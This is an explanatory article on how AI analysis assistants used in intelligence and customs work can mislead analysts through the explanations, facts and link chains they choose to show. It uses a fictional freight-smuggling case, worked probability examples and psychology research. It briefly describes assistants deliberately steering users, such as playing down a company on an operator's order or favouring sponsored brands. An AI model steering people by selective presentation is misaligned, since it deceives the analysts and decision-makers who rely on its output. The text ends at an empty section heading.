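# How AI assistants can steer human analysts to wrong conclusions through the hypotheses and connections they choose to show

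## What does an AI analysis assistant do, and where can it steer the analyst?

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from incomplete and often unreliable information for people who have to act on those conclusions. National agencies do this work to follow foreign armies and terrorist groups, and police forces and customs services do similar work to investigate crime. Many of these organisations now give their analysts an AI assistant, a system that searches a body of data and proposes explanations, links and summaries. The assistant picks the small part of the data that the analyst sees. Even if everything in that part is true, the analyst can reach a wrong conclusion because the assistant left out material that would have corrected it. Steering means moving an analyst towards a conclusion by choosing what to show, whether intentionally or not.

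### The analyst's job

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles.

The service carries out that delegated work in a less orderly way than its finished reports suggest. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) divides the work into two loops, a model Pirolli developed with Stuart Card at the Palo Alto Research Center. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for material, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds an explanation, checks it against the evidence and revises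 it until it fits as well as any explanation does. An odd fact found while foraging can suggest a new explanation, and a new explanation sends the analyst back to look for facts that nobody thought to collect. Pirolli, Card and Susan Hutchins of the Naval Postgraduate School also interviewed ten analysts about real assignments, and found that time pressure, heavy workload and hard judgments about which sources to trust made the job difficult.

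The loops end in a judgment. Under *ICD 203*, the analytic standards of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, an analyst should state how likely an event or development is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. An analyst can think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment if it rests on one questionable source.

In the fictional case used here, a customs analyst is looking at a freight company that ships machine parts through two ports. The port scales keep recording weights that differ from the company's declarations, some invoices carry the wrong goods codes, and one foreign customer shares an address with a firm that used to sell to an arms maker. The company may be smuggling weapons parts, misdescribing ordinary goods to evade customs duty, or trading lawfully with a careless shipping office. Any of these could produce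 the wrong weights and codes. The records include shipping declarations, bank transfers, company registrations, emails and the contents of several seized phones, far more than one person can read, so the analyst turns to an AI assistant.

### Who uses such assistants in 2026

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would also sort incoming material and flag trends. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Ellis said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but that is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgments, because a key judgment is where an analyst commits to an explanation. The CIA has already gone further by producing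 at least one intelligence report with no human involvement in the writing, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The CIA and Britain's MI6 were both using AI by 2024, according to the same article.

The US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants to use AI to sift large stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

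Law enforcement is also adopting AI. At the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), law enforcement was the most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop reported that immigration officers there have a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. British police are developing tools with Palantir that will let investigators use AI on data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

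One entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* is similar to the freight case. Customs and Border Protection has a tool that searches open-source and social media data for security risks and presents information to an officer or analyst, who reviews it by hand for breaches of immigration and customs law. DHS says nobody acts on the output alone. This protects against false alarms but much less against omissions, because the review starts from what the tool has presented.

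### From search to summary

Agencies publish little about how their own systems work, so the mechanics are easier to see in a research tool. In *VisPile*, Coscia and Endert (2025) describe a system they designed over a year with people from the US intelligence community. Six professional analysts then each used it for an hour on a practice dataset of 845 news reports about a kidnapping on an invented island.

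The work begins with search. The analyst types a question, and the software converts the question and every document into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match the question's. The analyst sees the ranking but not why one document ranks above another, and rarely looks far down the list. A query about weapons parts brings up documents whose text is close in meaning to the query. Suppose a port engineer wrote a note saying that the scale on the east quay gives weights that are too high. The note might explain half of the freight company's discrepancies, but because it doesn't resemble a document about smuggling, the search could rank it too low for the analyst to see. Coscia and Endert found a similar problem when they worked through the practice data. Looking up one man's name among the extracted facts led to documents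 on police investigations that the meaning-based search had missed.

The assistant next extracts names and events. In VisPile, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, goes through the documents one by one and reduces them to facts made up of an entity, a relationship and another entity, such as "John likes Sally". The designer chooses what a fact records, and the analyst doesn't see that choice. Suppose a driver dismissed by the freight company tells police he thinks it once supplied a drone maker. The model reduces this to "company supplied drone maker" and drops the driver's grudge and uncertainty, unless the designer made room for them. VisPile stores the source document with each fact, so an analyst can go back to the driver's statement, but is likely to do so only with some existing reason to doubt the fact.

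The assistant then joins the facts into a network. To do this, it has to decide which statements report the same fact and, in many systems, which names belong to the same person or firm. VisPile groups facts with similar meanings, keeps one representative of each group and attaches all the source documents to it. Coscia and Endert treat the number of documents as a rough sign of how well supported a fact is. That is reasonable when the documents are independent, but five newspapers that reprint one agency story would also count as five. VisPile did not try to match people, places and events across documents, which its designers list as a limitation. A system that does try can make other errors. If it merges two trading firms with nearly identical names, it can show the freight company with a business partner that appears in no record, and if it fails to merge two spellings of one name, it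 can miss a real partner.

With a network in place, the assistant can propose hypotheses. The hypothesis set is the list of explanations the analyst actually considers, and the assistant influences both what is on it and what comes first. VisPile has ready-made prompts for this stage, one for finding patterns and insights and another for generating questions that the documents raise. One of the six analysts used the second to find leads for starting an investigation. In the freight case, an assistant might offer just smuggling and duty evasion, and the evidence would then only shift the analyst's belief between those two.

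Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry about the timing of such suggestions. When people start making sense of a large body of material, their ideas are vague, and an assistant tends to turn these into definite statements before people have formed their own view. In crime analysis, for example, an AI system may join clues into a story by assuming the missing steps. They report no experiment but extrapolate from research on human teams, in which people who saw a colleague's insight too early risked fixating on it without checking its quality.

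An assistant may rank connection paths, which are chains of links through records that join two people, organisations or events. For example, a freight company rents a warehouse, the warehouse's owner sits on a board, and another member of that board once brokered arms. A large network contains a great many such chains, so somebody must decide which deserve attention. An assistant may prefer the shortest chains, those with the most documents behind them, or those that end at a name on a watchlist, and each preference can produce a different top result from the same data. In VisPile, the analyst moves from link to link by clicking on names, and the screen shows at most five facts at a time. The software picks the facts most similar to the text the analyst is already working with, so facts that resemble the current line of thought tend to come up first. Coscia and Endert say they do not know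 how the limit of five affected the analysts' thinking.

Last, the assistant writes the summary, choosing which events to present as the main ones, what order to put them in and how certain to sound. Cheng and Houben point out that a diagram with a confident explanation beside it can affect how an investigator connects the clues. The summary also depends on the earlier steps, because it uses nothing from documents the analyst didn't select.

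VisPile has two features for checking what the model has written. One matches each sentence of the answer to the most similar sentence in the selected documents. This is a sensible way to test whether the answer has a basis, but it cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. The other searches the full collection, beyond the analyst's selection, for the documents most similar to the whole answer and adds as many as five of them. Because it uses the answer as the query, it is more likely to add documents that give a similar account than documents that give a different one.

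Few analysts will make up for all this by reading more, because AI assistants appeal to them as a way to read less. One of the six said VisPile had "a lot of features for not reading documents" and that these were the ones to use. This is a concern because, according to UNH VisLab's *VTDP*, a University of New Hampshire guide to designing data displays, major insights rarely come during detailed analysis but usually depend on someone having done it.

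### Data that the analyst cannot check

Sometimes reading more is not even possible. Data is uninspectable when the analyst cannot check it, and there are four common reasons for that.

An analyst may be unable to read everything the assistant searches, most obviously because there is too much of it. Coscia and Endert designed VisPile for collections of about a thousand documents, which they already considered too many to read, and an agency's holdings are far larger. The assistant may also search files from a source whose identity the analyst isn't cleared to know. Privacy rules may let investigators run software over the whole contents of a phone but read only the messages relevant to the case. Other material may be in a form the analyst can't interpret. Pirolli's list of what analysts work with includes photographs, satellite images, maps and tables of numbers, and someone who can read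 a shipping invoice may be unable to read a radar image or an email in a foreign language.

Agencies may also be unable to inspect the assistant itself. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* describes a conflict between agencies, which need to understand their tools' training data, biases and failures, and companies that want to protect their intellectual property.

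An analyst may be fully or partly unable to check the assistant's work. An analyst who is fully unable can't open any of the records and has only the assistant's account. Partial inability is more common and easier to underestimate. The customs analyst can perhaps open every invoice the assistant cites and confirm that each is genuine, but this doesn't show whether the thousands of uncited invoices point the other way. Checking the citations may still make the analyst more confident in the assistant's conclusion.

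The next reader is even worse off than the analyst. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed are not passed on with the finished report. The article suggests AI could help, because software can record each step as it happens. A record of the sources and processing steps behind an output is called its provenance. It would help a good deal in the freight case, provided it also covered the documents the assistant found and set aside.

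### Selection, fabrication and intent

Steering by selection differs from fabrication, in which the assistant makes something up. Both happened in the VisPile sessions. The model invented a name for an acronym for one analyst, an error that anyone can catch by opening the source. With another analyst, it failed to produce a fact that was in the documents, and the analyst could not tell whether the documents lacked the fact or the model had missed it. An analyst did use the document-suggestion feature to find an answer that the model was not providing, but that analyst already knew the answer was there, which nobody knows in real casework. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old by 2026, and a current one would probably invent and overlook less. But a better model would not remove a limit of five facts on the screen, because that limit is a design decision.

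Steering can be deliberate. Someone who controls the assistant might instruct it to play down a certain company, and Cheng and Houben raise the possibility that an assistant for choosing accommodation favours brands that the AI company sponsors. Steering can also come unintentionally from a ranking formula. An assistant may have a lean, which is a tendency to favour one option where more than one is defensible, such as listing security threats ahead of clerical explanations. The customs analyst can't tell from the screen whether somebody planted a lean or nobody noticed it.

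How much harm this does depends on the analyst. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong and the analyst would have done better without it. Accepting a correct answer without much thought doesn't count. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than its accuracy warrants. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer an analyst sees on their later judgment, whether it came from a person or a machine. The six VisPile analysts seemed to differ in how vulnerable they were to these errors. One began with no trust in the model and read further before believing its output. Another trusted the model to find information in a large dataset better than a person could, and wanted to start from its answer.

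The second attitude may well be right about search, but it may become harder to reverse over time. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise the US Department of the Air Force to prepare for its analysts' sense-making skills to atrophy as they adopt AI, in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of military analysis. One remedy they suggest is building training datasets that help analysts recognise useful data for themselves.

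## What happens when the right explanation is not on the list?

An analyst can reason faultlessly from the explanations an assistant shows and still be badly wrong if the true explanation isn't among them. In the freight case, this could happen if the true explanation is duty evasion but the assistant proposes only weapons smuggling and lawful trade.

### What the omission does to a perfect reasoner

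Before opening the records, the customs analyst thinks it 10% likely that the company is smuggling weapons parts, 20% likely that it is evading duty and 70% likely that it trades lawfully but has a careless shipping office. These are the priors. The records contain a run of wrong weights and goods codes. The probability of such records is 0.6 if the company is smuggling or evading duty, and 0.1 if it is lawful but careless. To update the priors by Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each by the matching probability and then scales the products so they add up to 100%.

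| Explanation | Prior | Probability of these records | Product | Result with all three listed | Result without duty evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons smuggling | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 24% | 46% |
| Duty evasion | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 48% | not listed |
| Lawful trade | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 28% | 54% |

The probability of weapons smuggling nearly doubles, although the records are the same and the analyst has calculated correctly both times. The comparison between the two remaining explanations is still right, which is enough for ranking them, since weapons smuggling is six-sevenths as likely as lawful trade in both columns. But the absolute probabilities are wrong, because the 48% that belonged to duty evasion has been divided between the other two in proportion to their original probabilities. This error affects a decision to raid a warehouse, which depends on how likely the smuggling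 is, and the statement of likelihood that US analytic standards call for.

If the missing explanation should have a probability of q, leaving it out multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − q). If q is 10%, the other probabilities rise by about a tenth, which would change few decisions. If q is 48%, they are multiplied by 1.9, and if q is 90%, by ten.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind makes the error larger. Suppose a second batch of records comes in, separate from the first, with the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With all three explanations listed, weapons smuggling rises to 31%, duty evasion rises to 63%, and lawful trade falls to 6%. Without duty evasion on the list, weapons smuggling rises to 84%, because both batches count heavily against lawful trade and weapons smuggling is the only other explanation listed.

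A perfect reasoner could avoid all this by adding "some other explanation" to the list, with a prior of 20% and a 0.6 probability of producing the records. The results would then be the same as with duty evasion on the list. But choosing those numbers is difficult, because it is hard to judge how well an unstated explanation fits the records.

### The car that won't start

To test whether people make this allowance, psychologists used a more familiar problem, a car that won't start. *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), reports the experiments. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible faults into branches. The one for the car had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

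*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which college students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch of the tree caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Cutting a branch from a diagram doesn't change what goes wrong with cars, so students with a shortened tree should have added to "other" everything that the full-tree group attributed to the missing branches. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

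| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students whose tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed most of those branches' share of failures to the causes still listed. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree.

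Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 15 of the 38 percentage points that belonged in "other", while the students moved 6 of 39. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because only 29 of them took part across the two versions, but even they moved less than half of the points they should have. If the customs analyst did as well as the mechanics and gave "some other explanation" half of the 48% it should get, the analyst would still put weapons smuggling at 35% instead of 24%.

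The students' instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the page had a line for other problems. Many AI assistants carry a similar notice, and this result suggests that it won't do much. Removing large parts of the diagram also had little effect on how complete people judged it to be. These were everyday problems, and any driver could have thought of the ignition. An analyst asking why a foreign freight company misdeclares its cargo has less experience to draw on, and would probably find it harder to notice that an explanation was missing.

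In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason than people who saw the full one. So an assistant that lists only one way a company might break the law could make that way look too likely and lawbreaking in general look too rare. The first error matters more to an analyst choosing a charge, and the second to one deciding whether to open an investigation.

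### Why a named explanation seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

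P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The theory also assumes that a general description has less support than a list of what it contains. If B consists of B1 and B2, then

s(B) ≤ s(B1 or B2) ≤ s(B1) + s(B2)

Replacing a general description with such a list is called unpacking. Suppose the customs analyst weighs weapons smuggling, with support of 3, against "some innocent or less serious explanation", with support of 4. The judged probability of weapons smuggling is 3/7, or 43%. If the assistant then unpacks the alternative into duty evasion, a careless office and a faulty port scale, with a combined support of 7, the judged probability drops to 3/10, or 30%, though the analyst has learned nothing new about the company. If the assistant had instead listed several kinds of weapons smuggling, the probability would have gone up.

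The same thing happens to doctors. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. Doctors hardly need reminding that pain in the lower right of the abdomen can mean appendicitis, yet listing it with the other two diagnoses still changed their estimates.

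Redelmeier and colleagues also showed 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of one possible outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the estimates add up to 164%. The physicians tended to overestimate whichever outcome they were asked about. An AI assistant puts an analyst in the same situation when it asks them to confirm or reject one suspected explanation at a time.

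The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto judged either the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, and the averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. Support theory predicts this, because both possibilities are named and neither is grouped into a vague "other" category.

The effect also persists when people answer in words. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) gave 86 Dutch family doctors three cases, with either two diagnoses and "other" or five diagnoses and "other". The doctors marked their answers on a scale with numbers, verbal labels, or both. In all three cases and on every scale, the diagnoses that the short list grouped under "other" received a higher total probability when some of them were listed separately. Intelligence services have put a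 good deal of effort into standard phrases for likelihood. Such phrases can make a judgment easier to communicate, but they don't correct a judgment that a short list has already distorted.

### Disagreements about the cause

Psychologists agree more about the pattern than about its cause. Redelmeier and colleagues point to both memory and attention. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it can make ones they already knew about more prominent. They attribute the heart attack result to attention because the outcomes were just stretches of time, so there was nothing to forget.

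People do not seem to have been taking the researcher's question as a hint that an outcome was plausible. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so the question did not single out theirs. Tversky and Koehler also ruled out hints by having people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. An analyst using an assistant is in a different position, because the assistant may have listed an explanation for a reason, and taking the hint could be sensible.

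In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest a different explanation, that people start by giving every listed option an equal share and then don't adjust enough. Researchers call the equal share an ignorance prior because someone with no knowledge would choose it. Some of the medical results fit this closely. Gastroenteritis was one of three options on the short list and one of six on the long list, so equal shares would be 33% and 17%, and the doctors gave it 31% and 16%. A physician who considers a single outcome has two options, that it happens or that it doesn't, so the equal share is 50%. If estimates for each of four outcomes were pulled towards 50%, their total would be well above 100%. Ectopic pregnancy fits less well. The reported averages imply that doctors gave it about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, a much smaller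 drop than equal shares would produce.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) gives a third account. In this model, people imagine or recall a small number of cases, and then hedge towards the middle because a few cases aren't much to go on. If M possibilities cover everything, their judged probabilities should exceed 100% by

(M − 2) × a / (N + 2a)

where N is the number of cases a person samples and a is the strength of the hedging. With two possibilities the excess is zero, as in Toronto. With four, a hedging strength of 1 and ten sampled cases, the total would be 117%. To get near the 164% from Tel Aviv, N has to be about 1, which seems very few for experienced physicians, unless they hedge more strongly than that.

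The cause matters for the design of an assistant. A longer list of explanations repairs people's judgment if they simply forget possibilities, but if they lean towards giving each listed explanation an equal probability, it also leads them to give weak explanations more probability than they deserve. Both could well be true, in which case an assistant that lists more explanations would remind people of ones they had forgotten but also make them overrate the weak ones.

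The evidence for equal shares has held up, though with smaller effects. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 Americans in a repeat of four studies from 2003. The original researchers had asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two options, and others how likely the hottest day was to be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the two-option wording produced higher answers. Ding and Feldman found this again for the weather and several other questions, but not consistently for a question about a share price, or when people chose between a sure $10 and a bet on that share. The effect of wording on estimates may therefore not always carry over to decisions.

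Other results limit support theory. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's probabilities for only two possibilities could total more or less than 100%, where the theory implies exactly 100%. Spelling out a hypothesis can also lower the probability people give it if the examples are unlikely. Students gave a higher probability to death from "a natural cause" than to the same category with some unlikely natural causes written out. Confusing instructions may also have produced one of this field's findings, that people think an event more likely if it belongs to a large category. Perfecto, Nelson and Moore (2018) reached that conclusion in *The category size bias* after running eleven studies with over ten times the original sample. The fault-tree results rest on a different task, so this doesn't overturn them, but it is a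 reason to trust the direction of these effects more than their exact size.

### A complete list can still mislead

An assistant can shift an analyst's judgment without leaving anything out, for example by splitting one explanation into several entries. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the fault tree more important when they saw it split into two. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects, so the number of entries seems to matter more than the number of words.

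The size of the shift in the freight case depends on how strongly the analyst is drawn to equal shares. Suppose, for illustration, that the final judgment is 70% correct reasoning and 30% equal shares. With three explanations on the list, the analyst puts weapons smuggling at 27%, close to the correct 24%. If the assistant splits weapons smuggling into missile parts, drone parts and small-arms parts, but leaves duty evasion and lawful trade as single entries, weapons smuggling gets three of the five equal shares and the analyst's estimate rises to 35%. An assistant built to catch security threats could easily produce such a list, since its designers would have given it many categories for weapons and perhaps only one for clerical error.

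The wording of a question can have a similar effect. "Is this company smuggling weapons parts?" suggests two options, while "Which of these explanations fits the company?" suggests as many as the list contains. In one of the original studies that Ding and Feldman repeated, wording affected people's answers even though they had relevant information. They read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would hire 10 out of 100 applicants. Their median estimate of her chances was 40% when the question suggested a yes or no answer, and 23% when it presented her as one of the applicants.

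Order matters too, because the explanation people think through first comes to seem more likely. Men with experience planning searches for lost people rated it more likely that a missing person had left the search area when they had first considered five ways this could have happened. An assistant that opens with a page on how the freight company might be moving weapons, and mentions the port scales at the end, similarly steers the analyst toward the weapons explanation.

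People who see separate small probabilities for several routes to an outcome judge it less likely than people who see one total. This is called the "unlikelihood effect". *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) reports a fairly large effect of 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart reduced it to 0.23, and it vanished when the researchers presented the numbers as a maths problem. Naming three kinds of weapons smuggling may therefore make smuggling seem more likely when no numbers are given, but putting 8% beside each may make it seem less likely than a single figure of 24%. An assistant that shows separate probabilities should also show their total.

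### When a longer list helps

The same findings are also the best argument for using an assistant. An analyst who has spent a month on the theory that the company is smuggling weapons may no longer think of other explanations, and colleagues on the same case may have the same trouble. A language model can produce a dozen in seconds. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors do something similar themselves, by breaking the vague alternative to a favoured diagnosis into specific possibilities and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. They think this may reduce overconfidence.

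Analysts won't get this benefit from an assistant that only searches for more of what they already have. *Intelligence After Next*, by MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, says that AI is good at finding evidence for an analyst's hypothesis but does little to find evidence against it. It proposes combining several algorithms to pick out topics outside the original investigation, and building search tools that look for contradicting as well as supporting evidence. Current language models make both much easier, but someone still has to ask for alternatives or design the assistant to offer them.

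A longer list can change what people do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever, headache and tender sinuses to 148 medical students. She also had a long history of lupus, which she was treating with steroids. Some students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". Others read the same sentence with four more serious conditions added, among them an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% would order a head scan, compared with 32% in the second. The longer list could save the woman's life if she has an infection inside her skull, but it could lead to an unnecessary scan if she has sinusitis.

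The extra diagnoses would not harm a perfect reasoner, who would give each the small probability it warranted. But people give weak explanations too much probability. Suppose the assistant adds five far-fetched explanations to the full freight list, each warranting 1%. With the same illustrative mix of 70% correct reasoning and 30% equal shares, the analyst gives the five a total of 22% instead of 5%. Duty evasion falls from a correct 46% to 36%, and weapons smuggling from 23% to 20%. These errors are substantial, but smaller than the error from leaving out duty evasion, which raised weapons smuggling from 24% to 46%. On these numbers, a moderately padded list is safer than a list with a serious gap. However, padding takes up the analyst's time, and a list of fifty entries could leave too little time to investigate any of them properly.

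An explanation is most worth adding when it fits the evidence about as well as the current favourite and was at least as likely before the evidence came in. Duty evasion meets both conditions. Wrong weights and codes are equally probable under weapons smuggling and duty evasion, so finding more of them doesn't help the analyst tell the two apart. Checking the tariffs could help, because a duty evader would choose codes with a lower tariff, while a weapons smuggler would choose codes that avoid export controls, even at a higher tariff. But the analyst has little reason to check them if duty evasion isn't on the list. Analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against every explanation in a table, has the same weakness when an explanation is left out of the table.

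Listing a far-fetched explanation that has no evidence behind it and that no test could confirm does little except give it an equal share of the probability. Several versions of one explanation are better grouped under a single heading, so that the analyst assigns a probability to the whole group before dividing it among the versions. The assistant could do this grouping, as long as it describes the innocent explanations in as much detail as the sinister ones.

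None of these experiments used lists written by an AI system, and the participants knew they were answering a researcher's questions. Analysts who give machine output extra weight may react more strongly to an assistant's list than the doctors did to a printed one, and analysts who distrust the software may hardly react at all.

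## Why can a chain of true connections point to a false conclusion?

An analyst who has a list of every plausible explanation can still pick the wrong one if the assistant presents a persuasive set of links. Suppose it reports that the freight company rents a warehouse from a man who sits on a charity board with a retired general, and that the general's former aide now works for an arms broker. All four links could be true even if the company has never dealt with the broker. The more lawful companies have a similar chain, the less this one should worry the analyst.

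### How software finds and scores a chain

Link analysis turns records into a network where each person, organisation or event is a point and each recorded relationship is a line between two points. A path-finding algorithm starts at one point and follows the lines outward until it reaches another. The US National Security Agency did this with phone records and called it contact chaining. According to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the goal was to map an attacker's network or find connections between the attacker and people the agency already knew about.

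*Connecting the dots between news articles* (Shahaf and Guestrin, 2010) describes a system that finds a chain of articles connecting two news articles. An obvious method is to link similar articles and take the shortest path. Shahaf and Guestrin tried this with a 1998 report on President Clinton's affair with an intern and a 2000 report on the disputed presidential election. The path went through the Microsoft antitrust trial, a Palestinian plan to sell bonds in Europe and a Palestinian vote that Clinton watched. Each step was reasonable (the first two articles were both about court cases), but the chain as a whole made no sense.

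They decided to score each chain by its weakest step. In the simplest version, the score is the smallest number of words that any two neighbouring articles share, so a chain whose three steps share six, two and five words scores two. But a shared "judge" means more than a shared "page", and related articles may use different words. The full method therefore replaces the word count with a measure of influence:

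coherence(d1, …, dn) = the minimum over all steps i of Σ influence(di, di+1 | w)

Here d1 to dn are the articles, and the sum runs over words w. The software measures a word's influence by simulating random hops between articles and their words, and checking how much less often these lead from one article to the next when that word is a dead end. Each word can count only over one unbroken stretch of the chain, which penalises chains that drop a topic and return to it later.

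Newer methods keep the weakest-step rule but compare documents by meaning. *Narrative Trails* (2025), for example, looks for the path whose weakest step is as strong as possible. *A Survey on Event-based News Narrative Extraction* (2023) describes another method that also rewards chains for being relevant to the two endpoints, avoiding repetition and covering the important events. These criteria suit a news reader, but none of them measures how often an equally good chain would connect two unrelated events.

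Language models have changed what the analyst sees at the end of the search. *Semantic Bundling* (Coscia, Hua et al., 2026) describes AgentK, a tool by some of VisPile's creators. The user selects two distant entities, and the software lists the paths between them up to a maximum length. It can then keep only the shortest path, pick the paths least like the others or closest to a chosen topic, or sort all of them into groups. A language model writes a summary of each group and a label that reads like a single relationship.

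These settings affect the answer. When Coscia and colleagues loaded reviews of the film *Interstellar* and asked how the actor Matthew McConaughey was connected to it, the shortest path produced the label "delivers a standout performance in". Using all the distinct paths added "overshadows co-stars in". AgentK also lets the user describe the question behind the investigation, and passes the description to the model to guide the labels. A customs analyst who types "is this company smuggling weapons?" may well get labels about weapons.

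### How many chains arise by chance

Imagine a network of N people and companies, each with k links to others chosen at random. The freight company has k neighbours, those neighbours have about k² neighbours, and after L steps there are about k^L paths. The paths end all over the network, so the expected number that end at one particular arms broker is about

k^L / N

With a million entities and 30 links each, an unrelated company can expect the following.

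| Links in the path | Expected number of paths to the broker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 5 | 24 | almost 100% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of paths, assuming the paths are independent. On these numbers, a company picked at random is more likely than not to have a four-link path to the broker.

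Suppose 90% of the companies that really work with the broker have such a path. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is 90% divided by 56%, or about 1.6. Multiplying the analyst's odds by 1.6 raises a 10% suspicion to about 15%, which is hardly enough to justify a raid.

The analyst would learn more from finding no four-link path. Only 10% of the broker's real partners lack one, compared with 44% of unrelated companies, so the same 10% suspicion would fall to about 2%. An assistant that shows only the paths it finds leaves out this more useful result.

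Short paths are much better evidence than long ones. Even if only 40% of the broker's real partners have a three-link path to him, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises a 10% suspicion to 63%. At five links, nearly everybody has a path, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What hubs and clusters change

In real networks, unlike random ones, some entities are hubs with far more links than the rest, such as banks, law firms and agents who register companies. An entity with d links puts d(d − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours within two links of each other. That is 435 pairs for an entity with 30 links, but about 50 million for a registration agent with 10,000 clients, most of whom have never heard of one another.

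A Stanford study of phone records, quoted by the national security blog emptywheel, found that one voicemail number put 17.5% of the participants within two steps of each other. The number belonged to T-Mobile, which had over 45 million US subscribers, so it could connect tens of millions of people who shared only a phone company.

The National Security Agency's collection grew just as fast. In 2018 the agency had 14 court orders, each naming a phone number or other identifier with suspected links to terrorism. Following contacts for two steps from these identifiers produced 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB, or over a million numbers per order. Most of those numbers were probably two steps from the suspect.

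A tool can ignore hubs or give them less weight, but some tools direct analysts toward them. Coscia and Endert explain that VisPile suggests the most connected entities as places to click next. This helps an analyst learn who matters in an unfamiliar set of documents, but it is a poor way to find out whether two companies have a meaningful connection.

Links also form clusters. Businesses in a port deal with one another, so many of the freight company's links lead back to the same few hundred firms. Chance paths to anyone in shipping are therefore more common than the formula suggests, and chance paths to strangers in other trades are rarer. Arms brokers use freight companies, so lawful freight companies are probably closer to this broker in the network than the average entity is. If 85% of them have a four-link path to him, the likelihood ratio drops from 1.6 to 1.06 and the path provides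 almost no evidence.

### Searching many paths and showing one

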